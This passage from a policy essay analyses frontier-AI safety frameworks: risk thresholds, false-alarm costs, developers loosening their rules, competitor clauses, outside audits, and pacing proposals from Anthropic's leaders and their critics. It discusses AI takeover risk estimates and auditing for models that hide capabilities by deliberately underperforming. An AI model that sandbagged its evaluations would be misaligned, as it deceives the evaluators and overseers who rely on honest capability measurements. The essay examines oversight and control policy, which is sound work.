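Developers need a similar rule for retiring tests. A developer that drops a saturated test before it has a better one may have only staff opinion to rely on, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's research tasks. A framework could require developers to run the replacement alongside the old test on at least one model before retiring the old one. Although the saturated test would still not be useful, the rule would stop the developer from treating a gap in its test suite as a reason to relax, since the presumption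 applies until the new test works.

### What false alarms cost

Presumptions and wide margins catch more dangerous models, and they also slow down more harmless ones. Suppose a response costs F if it turns out to be unnecessary, and failing to respond to a dangerous model costs H. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, responding is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that

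p > F / (F + H).

If a needless delay costs $100 million and a missed danger costs $1 billion, the developer should delay when the probability of danger is above 9%. It should run a $1 million round of tests when that probability is above 0.1%.

A developer that considers only its own losses will set its line too high. If it would bear a tenth of the damage and other people the rest, it would delay only above 50%. This is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to choose the line.

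Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run gives some idea of how much a delay can set a company back. Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company's pause on general releases of new frontier models has delayed some launches, and that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

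The benefit may be much smaller than the delay suggests, because research continues while the big training run is paused and competitors carry on as before. A halt that applies to one company can be expensive for that company and still give everyone else very little extra time, although Anthropic also wanted those weeks to secure its model weights.

### Lines drawn on risk

A line can also refer directly to harm, for example by limiting the chance that a model contributes to 50 deaths in a year. Such a line keeps its meaning however people train or test models. Google DeepMind's line for help with weapons is partly defined by harm. In the version that METR surveyed, a model reaches the line if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The European Code of Practice also allows developers to include risk estimates in their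 tiers if they also define the tiers by capability.

The difficulty is getting from test results to a probability of harm. In its simplest form, the calculation is

extra harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 300 expected deaths a year. If it raises the chance to only 0.13%, it adds 30. Evaluators can't currently tell these cases apart. Anthropic's weapons-planning trial measured how much Opus 4 improved people's written plans, but nobody knows how a plan's score relates to the chance that an attack succeeds.

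AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a numerical example of the risk that people permanently lose control of AI. It covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. In the example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the risk limit comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

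The arithmetic works if the period lasts 18 months, because three companies that each add a 1% risk every month would accumulate a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. But the policy is meant to slow progress, so the period could last longer. Over 30 months, the total would be 60%, and each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep it at 40%. The policy therefore has to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, or the longer period of danger could cancel out the benefit of going slowly.

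A 1% monthly risk of permanent disempowerment is also very high. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the 1% figure to illustrate what one country might achieve alone, and did not derive it from test scores.

Under the proposal, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's future risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike a capability line, this would reward a company for choosing safer but less efficient algorithms. It would also allow faster progress when the case for safety is strong. However, companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. METR's existing risk reports contain no numerical estimates of this kind.

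For these reasons, the AI Futures Project considers risk limits the best regime in principle but the hardest to run well. It would begin with simpler rules, such as requiring companies to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Regulators would use a capability index to check whether these shares were slowing progress enough, and adjust them if not. This order seems sensible because companies and regulators could gain experience with outside auditors before anything depended on the auditors' opinions about risk.

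### Loosening the rules

Developers write their own frameworks and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The following month, Anthropic narrowed the insider threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. Microsoft later dropped its compute trigger.

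Some revisions are justified, since early frameworks contained guesses that later evidence contradicted. The timing of a revision is often more worrying than its content, because when a company loosens a requirement just before a model has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something or ran out of time. A framework could address this by applying stricter rules at once and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the company publishes the change.

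Other frameworks contain clauses about competitors that let a developer relax its safeguards without revising the framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, which would have required the company to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

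Meta builds the comparison into its thresholds, which depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, according to the excerpts in METR's survey. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

The argument for these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once attackers have the first. This is fairly convincing if anyone can download the first model, because nobody can take it back. The argument is weaker for a closed model, because its developer may add safeguards or withdraw it. Each additional model also gives attackers another chance to find safeguards that fail. If each model's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one set fails is 10% with one model and 27% with three. A competitor clause should at least lapse when the competitor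 fixes or withdraws its model.

National policy raises the same issue. The AI Futures Project would tighten its risk limit if China adopted similar regulation and loosen it if China sped up. It estimates that America leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. A clause that responds to China could therefore let American companies slow down somewhat before it had to loosen the limit. It would also require reliable information about Chinese models, which their developers have reasons to keep secret.

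### Outside checks

A developer that measures its own models, interprets the results and decides how to respond can weaken a trigger at any of these steps. Outsiders can check this work only as far as their access allows. The AI Futures Project describes levels of access ranging from public information, to answers to specific questions, to employee-level access and auditors who work inside the company. At the highest level, devices on a data centre's network could verify how the company uses its chips.

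METR's study of Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of deep access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it redacted extensively because the information could help other developers speed up. The public learned the conclusion and that part of the support was missing, which is better than an unmarked omission. But other experts could not check how METR had weighed evidence that it described as open to several interpretations. A regulator with security clearance and no commercial interest could see the full version.

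Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an audit of how companies use their compute. Each company would log all its workloads in chip-hours, along with details such as the user and type of work, and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In one of their examples, that share falls from 66% without a slowdown to 20% with one. They think the basic method would fail under the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. The audit would not measure capability, so it would have to accompany an index or another test of the finished models.

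Auditors also need to look for models that hide what they can do. The AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks to see whether its performance jumps, and using AI systems to search the company's records for training that taught the model to underperform.

### Kaplan's and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's leaders have argued for using several measures instead of one. Kaplan offered to work with other companies on shared measures of progress, and wrote that any complete regime would have to make up for the three weaknesses of pretraining loss. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

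The three measures that Anthropic already publishes would fill some of the gaps. Compute allocation covers reinforcement learning and experiments, which loss leaves out. The share of research done by AI shows how close the company is to automating its own progress, and the oversight measure shows whether people can still intervene. Evaluators from several outside organisations would check these figures, with access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. None of the measures would show whether a model could help build a weapon, so the set would still need dangerous-capability evaluations. The measures also have no lines attached, so they inform the public but can't yet serve as triggers.

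Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law that would turn such measurements into duties. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block both release and internal training.
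- Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic is trying voluntarily. At 14 index points a year, the frontier moves about half a point in 14 days and 3.5 points in 90. The longer wait would give evaluators about as much time as a quarterly testing schedule. It would still depend on how "significantly more capable" is defined, because a developer could release a series of small improvements that each fell short of that threshold. The AI Futures Project's version avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring capability. It would let companies use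 only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.

Amodei's threshold principle is stricter than the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend the model. The draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which would have little evidence to show the judge if the test were saturated. Under Amodei's principle, a model would stay blocked until its developer had made it safe enough, which is closer to presuming that the line has been crossed.

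*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees, and also supports Amodei's view that compliance should not shield companies from being sued. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he sees limited value in competitors copying them.

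In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a different objection to Amodei's first essay in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The November principles partly address this by giving government the power to block models. They leave open who would choose the thresholds, and Anthropic has more of the relevant data than any regulator.

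Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, raises a more basic objection. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic law can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Their disagreement affects where a line should go. A trigger needs a margin of a few months if that much extra work can make a model safe, but if the work takes years, even the widest margin in the table above is much too small.
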